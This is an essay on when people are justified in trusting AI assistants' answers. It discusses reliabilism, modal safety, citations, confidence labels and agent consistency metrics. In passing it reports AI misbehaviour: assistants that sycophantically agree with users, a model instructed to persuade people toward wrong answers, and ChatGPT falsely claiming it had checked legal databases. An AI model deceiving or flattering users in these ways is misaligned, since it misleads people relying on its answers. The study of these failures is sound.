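# Grounds for trusting an AI system's answers: track record, coherence and the developer's accountability

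## What it means to trust an answer

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. Whether people should believe its answers is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Psychologists study when people do believe them, which can be very different from when they should.

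A woman asks a general AI assistant whether she can take two medicines together. It replies clearly and courteously that the combination is safe at normal doses, and adds a sensible precaution. She knows no pharmacology and has no pharmacist to ask, so she cannot check the answer. A ground for belief is a fact that would make it reasonable for her to believe the answer, whereas a cue, such as the courteous tone, merely leads her to believe it.

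### Relying on things and trusting people

People rely on many things that owe them nothing. A driver relies on his car to start on a cold morning, and he may be angry if it doesn't, but the car hasn't wronged him. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the disappointment a device can cause from betrayal, which takes a person.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, calls the two attitudes object trust and interpersonal trust. Object trust, such as a skydiver's trust in a parachute, consists largely of reliance. Interpersonal trust requires more, since one can rely on a person one does not trust. In Pritchard's example, a slapdash tax adviser's boss regularly audits his work, so the customer has good reason to expect a correct tax return but no reason to trust the adviser. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a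 survey of the philosophical literature, call what trust adds to reliance an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. For example, a patient who trusts a physician relies on her training and also expects her to act in the patient's interest. Unlike someone relying on an object, the patient may demand an explanation or an apology if she does not.

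The woman with the medicines may not need the extra factor. Pritchard borrows a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which a creationist teaches evolution accurately and well because her job requires it. Pritchard thinks that pupils who found out would feel betrayed, since their teacher never believed what she told them, but that they can and should rely on what she taught. The woman is in much the same position as those pupils, because she needs the answer to be right far more than she needs it to be sincere. Pritchard, however, holds that an assistant cannot give its word, and that it does not merit object trust either, because even a mostly accurate source may go wrong too easily. The extra factor may still matter for another reason, which is that the company behind the assistant can make promises and break them.

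Trusting an answer can mean just relying on the source without checking that particular answer. Magnus (2025) uses the word in about this sense in *On trusting chatbots*. When an online shop lists a product as out of stock, he believes it and acts on it, though he would not be shocked to learn that the site was wrong. He asks whether a chatbot's output deserves even that much trust.

### Two kinds of justification

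Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. Durán and Pozzi stress the difference because either can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her. Prejudice causes the opposite error when it leads people to disbelieve a trustworthy speaker. So the popularity of AI assistants is poor evidence that people should believe them.

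Epistemologists disagree about what "ought" demands here. Internalists look to the reasons the believer could give. Magnus leans this way, and adapts a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins to say that people should not trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. Externalists look to facts about the source, above all the share of its statements that are true, whether or not the believer knows those facts. On the externalist view, a child who reads the temperature off an accurate thermometer has a justified belief even if she has no idea how thermometers work.

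Alemi's patients had a reason to believe her, since she held a psychiatrist's position, but the fact that normally supports that reason was missing. Suppose instead that the woman's assistant is excellent on drug interactions but she doesn't know it. She then has no reason to believe the assistant, and she would have believed a bad one just as readily. A fully adequate ground for trust is a fact about the source that the user, or somebody acting for her, can find out.

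Durán and Pozzi describe two rival ways to find out whether an algorithm is reliable. One is transparency, which means tracing how the system reaches its outputs. In the other, computational reliabilism, people accept that the system's inner workings will stay obscure and look for other signs of reliability, such as technical robustness and a fit with established scientific practice. Magnus doubts that transparency would help a user much, because companies keep many of the details secret and even someone who knew them all could not work out from them how likely a given answer is to be true.

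### How an answer comes about

Any such fact has to be about the right thing, and "the assistant" consists of several layers. The bottom layer is a large language model, an algorithm that takes a string of text and predicts what comes next. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is made in two phases. In pre-training, developers run the algorithm over an enormous body of text, from which it picks up patterns of language, fact and reasoning. In post-training, they use expert annotators and human feedback to make it behave like an assistant. Researchers often blame this feedback for sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users who are wrong, so a user who asks hopefully whether two tablets are "fine together" may bias the reply toward yes.

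The company that runs the assistant can place hidden instructions ahead of the user's question. The model processes these instructions, the conversation so far and the new question as one text. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software samples from them piece by piece until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely option. Because of this sampling, the same question can receive different answers, and Aydin and colleagues note that outputs vary even under settings that should make them identical. Some assistants also use tools. They may search for documents and use them to compose the answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation.

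*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a persuasion experiment that shows how much the layers matter. The researchers used one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at one temperature, and kept each participant's five conversations in a single running text so that the model could refer back. Only the hidden instructions changed which side the model took. It argued for correct answers to science and logic questions with some participants, and with others for wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly under different instructions. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor". They could have learned almost nothing about the advice they were getting from a test of GPT-4.5's knowledge.

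OpenAI has since retired that version. Developers also change their systems between conversations, and users seldom learn of it. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that drew public ridicule, it may have improved in general, or the engineers may have patched only that answer. A user trusts the whole deployed system, which consists of the model, its instructions, tools, sampling settings and version.

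### Why the usual checks work poorly

Readers already have ways of vetting strangers' claims. Magnus takes five that people use online and tries each of them on chatbots.

The most obvious ground for trust is authority. A patient believes a hospital leaflet because a hospital published it. Magnus denies that a chatbot could have this kind of authority, because it models only how people talk and has no independent connection to what they talk about. In his view, its output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, speech produced without concern for truth. His example is two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the decisions were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked the legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

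Magnus considers the objection that a text predictor can apparently model something beyond text. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on records of the board game Othello and found strong evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus answers that a general assistant's training mixes Othello games with histories of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play, so any model of the board sits inside a model of discourse, and other material can overwhelm it. That may be right, but it does not fully establish his conclusion. A printed table of drug interactions has no concern for truth either, yet pharmacists treat it as an authority because competent people compiled it and stand behind it. If an assistant lacks authority, the reason cannot be only that it has no inner regard for truth. The reason must also lie in how its answers are produced or in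 who is accountable for them. The lawyers' case is also dated, since an assistant with search tools can now consult a database, though the user still has to hope that it found the right page and reported it faithfully.

Style is a weaker reason to trust an answer. A person who writes like a pharmacologist usually knows some pharmacology, because people tend to learn the language and the knowledge together. But training on expert prose gives a model the language without guaranteeing the knowledge, so a wrong answer about the two medicines will read just as well as a right one.

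Readers can also apply the sniff test, judging a claim by whether it sounds plausible. Magnus grants that this works for rejecting nonsense. ChatGPT once told him that the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and a reader can see the mistake without knowing the thesis. But passing the test proves little, since a chatbot gives no dependable sign of whether it is asserting something or guessing. The test doesn't help in the medicines case, because "safe together" and "do not combine" are both plausible claims about two drugs.

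A more careful user might ask the assistant questions she can already answer, and trust it on the rest if it does well. Magnus calls this calibration, though in AI research the word usually means the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The method works on people because a person's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the user's does. With ChatGPT, Magnus got decent answers about the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but often terrible ones about the closely related thesis with the three names. The good answers also helped to produce the bad ones. When asked about the thesis with no earlier conversation, ChatGPT replied that it had no information, but after a conversation on inductive risk it wrote several paragraphs. These trials used an early model in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often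 this happens today. They do show that a few correct answers about common painkillers don't guarantee correct answers about a rarer pair of drugs.

The last check is to ask several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the user little better off than asking once, and that a user who also consults a traditional reference work might as well have started there. He allows that other checks exist and that people can combine them, and claims only that the familiar ones do not supply the clear reason his rule requires.

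### What people respond to instead

Users believe assistants anyway, and experiments give some idea of why. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot exchange about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times the correct one. Across the three topics, participants rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63.

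Many of the screenshots also carried a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers had attached to right and wrong answers alike. Answers marked high-confidence scored 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Participants who saw these signs were slightly more sceptical of medical answers than of the others, but the analysis found no evidence that they were better at telling right medical answers from wrong ones. They were rating a picture with nothing at stake, and some would presumably take more care over their own tablets, though care alone would not tell them the correct dose.

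It is also unclear how people interpret such a label. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users, some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One user thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she did not need to.

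Citations should be better than labels because a reader can follow them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tested whether their mere presence affects trust. Participants asked any question they liked and received an answer from ChatGPT with no citation, one citation or five. Some participants got genuine links, while others got links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Aydin and colleagues, summarising prior work, report that citations raise trust significantly even when they are random. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) describes similar findings for fabricated references, and adds that trust typically falls once users check the references and find them wrong. A citation therefore gives grounds for trust only to readers who open it, though it can raise the trust of those who don't. Ryser and colleagues'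 review also lists fluent prose and a confident tone among the things that raise trust regardless of accuracy.

Experience with an assistant may not teach people whether to trust it unless they also learn the correct answers. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students discussed four questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong, and then a fifth on which it disagreed with them. When nobody told the students the correct answers to the earlier questions, they adopted the assistant's view on the fifth 90% of the time if it had been right throughout and 89% of the time if it had been wrong throughout. A later experiment with 420 students made persuasion harder by using a last question that each student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who learned the correct answer after each round, 67% gave in to a previously accurate assistant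 and 21% to a previously inaccurate one. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Much of the persuasion in the same experiment came from conversation itself. Students who talked with the assistant came round to its wrong answer 42% of the time, against 17% for those who saw only a one-line message naming that answer. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since the researchers had instructed the model to persuade as effectively as it could. In their first conversations, on questions where they already held firm views, students came round to a true answer more often than a false one (84% against 57%). That difference disappeared on the questions where they felt least sure. This fits Magnus's account of the sniff test, and it suggests that the woman with the medicines, who is asking because she does not know, may be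 as likely to accept a false answer as a true one.

She is also unlikely to get the feedback that helped the students. If she takes both tablets and feels well, the answer may have been right, or the harm may be slow or rare. She needs a fact about the source that bears on whether the answer is true, and there are three main candidates. The system may have a track record of being right on questions like hers. It may have commitments that are consistent with one another, stay the same from one conversation to the next and can be inspected. Or its developer may be accountable for the answer, meaning that it must explain an error, correct it and face consequences for it.

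## Track record as a reason to believe

A driver whose car has started every cold morning for six years has reason to expect it to start tomorrow, even if he doesn't know how an ignition works. Perhaps the woman with the two medicines likewise has reason to believe the assistant's answer if the assistant is usually right about such questions, even though no one can follow how it arrived at that answer.

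### Reliable processes and opaque computers

According to process reliabilism, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) illustrates this with Peter, who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because he has counted. Counting small numbers almost always gives the right result, so Peter's belief is justified, and he doesn't first have to prove that counting works.

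A run of luck does not make a process reliable. Durán and Formanek use Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more probable if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced it by chance. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), a restatement of the theory, describes reliability as a propensity, meaning what a system would usually do across a suitable range of cases if they came up. A track record is only evidence of that propensity. This matters more for an assistant than for a coffee machine, because the assistant's record consists of answers to other people's questions, and many of those answers came from versions that the developer has since replaced.

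The application to computers began with a worry about simulations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to anyone who doesn't know every part of it that bears on whether the result is justified. Nobody can go through every step of a large simulation as a mathematician can go through a proof, so if justification required that, nobody could justifiably believe the result. Durán and Formanek reply with computational reliabilism, which puts the simulation in the place of m. On this view, researchers may believe a simulation's results if it is a reliable process, even if they can't go through all its steps.

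Durán and Formanek demand more than Goldman in one respect. For Goldman, Peter needs no evidence that counting is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require a researcher who relies on a method for checking simulations to be able to give reasons for thinking it works. Those reasons will usually rest on further methods, which need reasons of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends. The extra demand still suits the woman's case, because she cannot use a ground for trust that nobody can find out about.

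### Signs of reliability in a chat assistant

If nobody can inspect the steps of a computation, evidence that it is reliable has to come from outside it. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán later grouped a longer list of "reliability indicators" under technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into the system, and scrutiny by communities. These indicators come from scientific computing, and some apply to a chat assistant better than others.

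Verification checks whether a program correctly implements its mathematical model. Engineers can verify that an assistant's software does its arithmetic properly, but no one wrote a model of drug interactions for it to follow, so the software can pass this check and still give a false answer about two medicines. Validation, which compares outputs with the world, suits an assistant much better. Pharmacists can write a few hundred questions, put them to the system and mark the answers. They must also judge whether the test resembles the intended use, which is hard because a general assistant has no particular intended use.

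Robustness analysis means checking whether a result holds across different models. In Durán and Formanek's example, Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy once with individuals and once with subpopulations linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the subpopulation model predicted an epidemic 5–10% larger. Agreement between such different models suggests that the timing is not an artefact of either. Two chat assistants are rarely this different, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

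A history of implementations helps because engineers tend to keep methods that work and drop those that fail. Durán's cautionary case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. Its error messages were cryptic, and nobody had trained the operators to interpret them. A chat assistant that gives a wrong answer usually displays no error message. Durán and Formanek also warn that a method with a good history in one field may fail in another. A general assistant works in many fields, so the woman can infer very little about its answers on tablets from its success at writing computer code.

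Expert knowledge is, by their own account, a rather weak source when it stands alone, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán gives it a larger role and counts as experts physicians or chemists who know nothing about programming but supervise what the programmers build. Expert annotators also help train assistants, but a user asking about her medicines cannot find out whether any of those annotators knew about them, or how much of what they taught the model it retained after the rest of its training.

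Durán also thinks that a system's outputs need some connection to an established body of knowledge, and he uses a face-classification study to argue that accuracy cannot replace that connection. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on over 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but the score is strictly the chance that it rates a random face from the "criminal" group as more likely to be criminal than a random face from the other group. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán denies that this justified calling anyone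 a criminal, because nothing in the network reflected what psychologists, sociologists or lawyers know about crime.

He contrasts it with BenevolentAI, a system that searched a structured map of diseases, genes and drugs and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. A chat assistant falls somewhere between the two. Its training text includes much pharmacology, but its developers did not build pharmacology into it in a form that a pharmacologist could inspect and approve. Durán allows that experts can also supply the missing connection afterwards by testing an output against what they already know.

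His social indicators, such as debate, replication and clinical trials, serve this purpose. After the baricitinib proposal, other doctors warned that the drug could leave some patients vulnerable to other viruses, and the researchers accepted that limit on their result. Debate can also expose a figure that is accurate but misleading. A network that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. The statistics were correct, but they reflected the special care that asthmatics receive, while physicians had assumed that the risk scores were calculated as if every patient received the same care. Many specialists debated the single baricitinib proposal, but the woman's answer will get no such scrutiny because an assistant answers individual users in private.

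Durán gives no formula for weighing the indicators and says that their importance depends on the context. A chat assistant has to be judged mostly on validation, because the other indicators either don't apply to it or concern the technology as a whole. But it is not obvious which questions the validation should cover. The face classifier's validation may have been too narrow, since Durán remarks that one can doubt the classifier would have done as well on a larger and more varied set of faces.

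### Which success rate counts

Suppose testers have put 10,000 questions to the version of the assistant that the woman uses. She asked whether her two medicines were "fine together", which hints at the answer she would like. The figures in this table are invented.

| Class of question | Asked | Answered correctly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question put to this model | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
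| Medical questions | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Questions about combining two medicines | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| Questions on any subject that hint at the hoped-for answer | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Questions about combining two medicines that hint at the hoped-for answer | 20 | 15 | 75% |

If "reliable" means right at least nine times in ten, her belief is justified if we classify the process behind it as the assistant answering medical questions, but not if we classify it as the assistant answering questions about combining medicines. Both descriptions fit the same run of the same program. This is the generality problem. Any process that produces a belief belongs to many types, each with its own success rate, and reliabilism alone does not determine which type counts.

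Using the narrowest possible class would make every true belief justified, including lucky guesses. That class contains only this question, asked by this woman on this occasion, so its success rate is either 100% or 0%. Chat assistants offer a way around this problem because their answers vary from one run to the next. Testers could ask the system her exact question 100 times, and if 83 of the replies were right, this very narrow class would have a meaningful success rate of 83%. But someone would have to know the correct answer to mark the replies, and she could ask that person instead.

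A narrower class of questions matches a user's question more closely, but it has fewer test results, so the system's accuracy on it is less certain. If the system answers 950 out of 1,000 questions correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 93% to 96%. If it answers 15 out of 20 correctly, the interval runs from about 53% to 89%.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) mentions the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's argument that nobody can say how reliable a process is without a method for choosing the range of cases over which to measure it. Durán treats this as a question of methodology and leaves it aside, but his own work contains an example of the problem. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, reportedly did well in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried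 it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán says that such a system may be reliable only locally. A hospital in Seoul that looked up the program's success rate for cancer patients in general would have used the wrong range of cases.

A sensible rule is to consider only the features that affect the assistant's success. The colour of the woman's phone doesn't, but the wording of her question may, because assistants tend to agree with their users, and so may the rarity of her medicines. The rule doesn't solve the problem in principle, because somebody still has to discover which features matter and may miss some. Under this rule, though, a high score on "medical questions" gives her only a weak reason to believe the answer until somebody has checked that the score holds up for questions like hers.

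### Whether the support is of a familiar kind

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, doubts that a track record could be enough reason to trust even a single, well-tested model. He writes about scientists who use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which is also used to build chat assistants. He assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on these networks, and asks whether philosophers already recognise this kind of justification.

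He denies that past success is the whole answer. The record of deep learning in general leaves out countless failed models that nobody hears about, and scientists rightly ignore that record when they assess a particular network. A particular network's record comes from a test set, a random sample from the same source as the training data, so a good score supports predictions about more data of the same sort. But networks with equal test scores can behave very differently in use, and in many fields unusual cases are so frequent and varied that a test set will miss many of them. Someone who understood the network's workings could perhaps predict where it would fail, but nobody understands them well enough.

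People believe instruments because a physical process connects the reading to the thing measured. A Geiger counter works because a radioactive particle sets off a cascade of electrons in the tube. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on telescopes before they understood refraction, because a physical process linked the image to the sky. According to Duede, no such process links a network's output to its subject. Computer simulations also lack this link, but scientists know which mathematical principles a simulation applies and when those principles hold. Nobody can state the principles that a trained network applies. Human experts can give reasons. A physicist may take a mathematician's word for a theorem, but only because somebody has checked the proof. Even if a network had reasons, Duede argues, other people could not examine them. He concludes that belief in these systems needs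 a new kind of justification, and he looks to experiments on the networks themselves to provide it.

The woman's case is easier than the ones Duede has in mind. He grants that opacity does no harm where people can verify the outputs independently, and somebody already knows the answers to most of what users ask an assistant. Pharmacologists can check a large sample of its answers about drugs, which they could not do for a network that predicts something nobody has measured. An assistant will also give reasons on request, and an expert can judge their quality without knowing whether the assistant used them to reach its answer. Duede's objection still holds in part, because nobody can check every answer in advance, and the unchecked ones will include most of the unusual cases.

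### The user and the stakes

Computational reliabilism may also be measuring the wrong thing. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out that the theory is about beliefs, and that a belief depends on what a person makes of the output. Their example is KIARA, a project to develop a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that there is a door beyond any reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the software's limitations will be more cautious. Both form their beliefs from the same output, but only the second person does so by a reliable process.

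Likewise, a pharmacist who reads "safe at normal doses" would want to know what the answer assumes about the patient's age, kidneys and other tablets. The woman may take a third medicine and not realise she should mention it. She will end up with false beliefs more often than the pharmacist, even when the assistant gives them both the same answers, so a score for the assistant alone will overstate how reliable it is for her. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán now counts the setting in which people use an algorithm as part of the process, but complain that he does not work out the consequences.

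They also complain that the theory does not say how high a success rate has to be. They think it depends on how bad an error would be, and they explain why with a well-known pair of cases about a bank. A man means to pay in a cheque on Friday, sees a long queue, and goes home because he remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a delay would mean a small fine, most people would say that he knows the bank will be open. If it would mean disaster, they feel that he should have checked, though his evidence is the same. Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge "pragmatic encroachment", and many reject it. They can say that the man knows just as much in both cases but has more reason to double-check in one. On either view, the woman should want better evidence about drug interactions than about house plants.

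The kind of error matters as well as the number. Suppose that 20 of the 100 invented questions about combining medicines concern dangerous pairs, and that the assistant's 12 mistakes were to call 2 safe pairs dangerous and 10 dangerous pairs safe. It would be right 88% of the time but miss half the dangerous pairs. Of its 88 "safe" answers, 10 would be wrong, and those are the errors that could hurt somebody.

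An ordinary user cannot work any of this out for herself, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify a system together with the people who use it. The certifiers would need a "construction model", a document that lists the system's main parts, the design choices behind them and the problems the developers foresee. A certificate would give the user a ground for trust that she could find out about. It would have to name the version and the users it covers, and it would effectively lapse whenever the developer changed the system.

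Durán defends reliabilism against a more radical objection about stakes from Humphreys, who thinks that one sufficiently bad error can show that a system is not reliable, however good its statistics. In Durán's example, the guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket included parts that had worked well on the Ariane 4. On the new rocket's faster trajectory, a number became too large for the space the software had for it, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

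Durán answers that such a failure should make people look for what was wrong with their evidence of reliability. If the evidence held only under certain conditions, they should suspend judgement until those conditions return or somebody adapts the system. A face recogniser that fails on people in masks, for example, may still be reliable on bare faces. The error may also have been a random glitch. To check, Durán proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. He regards a glitch as epistemic bad luck and still judges the system reliable.

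This seems right about conditions, but the test works less well on a system that samples its answers. A systematic fault in a chat assistant may appear in only some of its replies. If it appeared in three runs out of ten, it would appear in both of two runs only 9% of the time, and the tester would usually dismiss it as bad luck. Calling random errors bad luck also raises a deeper difficulty, because if an assistant can give a false answer by chance, its true answers may be partly good luck.

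### Whether a true answer could easily have been false

Pritchard centres his case against trusting generative AI on that thought. Generative AI systems, which include chat assistants, produce text or images after training on very large datasets. Pritchard grants that their answers are very likely to be accurate.

1. Trusting a source involves relying on it, so a source is trustworthy only if it is appropriate to rely on it.
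2. Relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome one wants from it is safe, in the sense that it could not easily have failed to occur.
3. The answers of generative AI are mostly true, but they could easily have been false, because the system is indifferent to truth.
4. Therefore generative AI is not a trustworthy source of information.

Safety here is a modal property, meaning that it depends on what could have happened as well as on what did. It is unrelated to "AI safety". Pritchard also holds that knowledge requires safety, and therefore that nobody can come to know something merely by trusting such a system.

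He distinguishes safety from reliability by imagining a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it very nearly fails whenever someone pulls the cord. It is statistically reliable, but he thinks nobody should trust it. His other main case is someone who believes her lottery ticket has lost just because the odds against it are enormous. She is almost certainly right, but she does not know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because such newspapers take great care over lottery results. Yet newspapers do misprint things, and in a large enough lottery a misprint might even be more likely than a win, so knowledge must require more than a high probability of being right.

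It is hard to dispute that trust involves appropriate reliance, at least where trusting an answer just means relying on its source without checking. The demand for safety is more doubtful. Pritchard says skydivers carry a reserve parachute because it means a fatal failure could not easily happen, not because the main parachute has a low success rate. But if each parachute failed once in a hundred jumps, independently of the other, both would fail only once in 10,000, so a skydiver who cared only about probability would carry a reserve too.

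The flawed parachute also alarms people for a reason that a reliabilist can accept. If it nearly fails every time, a little wear or damp could make it fail often, and its 99% record is then poor evidence about the next jump. Durán, who understands reliability as a propensity over a range of conditions, could say that the parachute was never very reliable. This makes modal safety much easier to understand, because in practice it means that a success rate would hold up under small changes. It is reasonable to ask this of an assistant, since its conditions change slightly whenever a user rewords a question or the system is updated.

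But the lottery case seems to commit Pritchard to something stricter, because the belief there is unsafe even though the odds are excellent and stable. A medical test might be wrong once in a hundred uses because one strip in a hundred is defective and nobody can tell which. The strip used could easily have been a defective one, so on a strict reading no result from the test is safe. Yet doctors can sensibly treat the result as strong evidence and repeat the test when a lot depends on it. Pritchard could reply that they are reasoning from a known failure rate, not simply trusting the test. That may be so, but it means that people can reasonably act on an unsafe source if they know how often it goes wrong.

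Pritchard adds that anyone would be appalled if an acquaintance tore up their lottery ticket because it had probably lost. The stakes can also explain this reaction, since keeping the ticket costs nothing and it might be worth a fortune. The same person can reasonably rely on having lost when she decides not to buy a yacht. So safety looks plausible as a condition on knowledge but too strong as a condition on reasonable reliance. Applied strictly, it would rule out any system that samples its answers, even one that erred once in a billion times, because another draw could always have produced the error.

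This helps the woman less than it might seem to because, unlike a doctor who knows a test's failure rate, she does not know how often her assistant is wrong about questions like hers. If its errors cluster on rare drugs, its answers about common ones may be safe even in Pritchard's sense, while its answers about rare ones are much worse than average. His argument also faces a generality problem, because "generative AI" is a very wide class to call unsafe.

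Pritchard calls it unsafe because it is indifferent to truth. Indifference alone cannot be enough, since a printed table of drug interactions is also indifferent and that did not disqualify it. Pritchard himself compares these systems to a thermometer, whose readings could not easily have been wrong. The answers would be unsafe if nothing in the system or around it kept them true when conditions varied a little. He has some evidence that such safeguards are missing. Changes to an image that no human eye can detect may turn a system's description from accurate to completely wrong. He also mentions invented sources, which assistants present in the same way as real ones.

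He puts more weight on how the systems respond to a challenge. When a user points out a false statement, he says, the system usually withdraws it at once. A mistaken expert would have been trying to get it right, and we would expect a liar to stick to the story. He infers that the system was neither mistaken in the expert's way nor lying, and was never concerned with truth.

Sycophancy could also explain the retractions, which can be tested by challenging the system's true answers too. If it retracts those just as readily, the retractions reflect a habit of agreeing and are weak evidence of how the original answers came about. If it defends the true answers and retracts the false ones, it has some ability to tell them apart, which hardly looks like indifference. In either case, the retraction of false answers does not establish what Pritchard wants it to. Assistants also do not always retract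 false answers, as the lawyer with the invented court decisions found.

However, a trained tendency to agree with the user is not reassuring. If the woman could have turned a correct warning into "that should be fine" by sounding doubtful, the true answer she received could easily have been false. Pritchard would then be right that her answer was unsafe, though for a different reason.

Assistants that look things up are the hardest case for Pritchard, and he does not discuss them in detail. Suppose the system finds the entry for the two medicines in a drug database and reports its contents. If the entry had read "do not combine", the answer would have been different. The answer depends on the entry somewhat as a Geiger counter's reading depends on radiation, and this can make the answer safe even if the language model itself is indifferent to truth. But the system has to search when it should,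 find the entry for the right drugs, and report it without dropping a condition about dosage. If each step independently succeeded 97% of the time, all three would succeed only about 91% of the time (the figures are again invented). Pritchard leaves room for trustworthy systems in future, but he doubts that "agentic" AI, which acts more autonomously, will be among them, because developers usually describe it as an extension of generative AI.

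He limits his conclusion to people whose only basis for a belief is the system's answer. Someone who also has independent support for the answer can gain knowledge, provided that the two together make it hard for her to go wrong. For example, the woman could ask the assistant which page of the leaflet covers her other medicine, and then read that page. She would no longer be trusting the assistant's answer, but it would have saved her most of the search.

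## What the measured record of current systems shows

Many published test results for AI systems consist of a single figure, the share of tasks a system got right when it tried each one once. The woman with the two medicines could use it to estimate roughly how often the system is right on questions like those in the test, but not whether it would give her the same answer tomorrow or whether she should trust it more when it claims to be sure.

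Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these things separately for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They tested the models as agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. They call an agent's success rate "accuracy" and use "reliability" for a combined score that is meant to be independent of accuracy.

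### Running the same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers, which an agent must find by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated airline and handles customers' requests to change or cancel bookings. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up as it should. The researchers used 26 of these tasks.

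The researchers ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero so that the model always picked the most likely continuation. Results still varied from run to run, for reasons such as hardware rounding and changes in server load.

Let p be the share of the five runs in which an agent succeeded at a task. Outcome consistency averages a simple function of p over all T tasks:

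C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose two systems both score 50% on a benchmark. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so p is always 1 or 0, and C is 1. The other solves every task half the time, so p is always 0.5, and C is 0. (In a real test with five runs it would score about 0.2, because five coin tosses can't split evenly and sometimes all land the same way.)

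These two systems have the same accuracy, but testers can find out which tasks the consistent one fails and warn people not to use it for those. They can't do this for the erratic one because, given five attempts at each task, it would succeed at least once on 97% of them and every time on only 3%.

The outcome-consistency scores in an earlier, preprint version of the paper are too low because of an error in the formula. The researchers explain the error on their results website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The old formula used an estimate of variance that was too large by a factor of 5/4 for five runs, so any task without a unanimous result got a negative score, which the formula then raised to zero. A task that an agent solved four times out of five therefore counted as no more consistent than one it solved three times.

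On the corrected formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 71% and an outcome consistency of 0.71. With five runs, a task that splits four to one contributes 0.36, and one that splits three to two contributes 0.04. An average of 0.71 therefore means that GPT-5.5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between 30% and 45% of the tasks.

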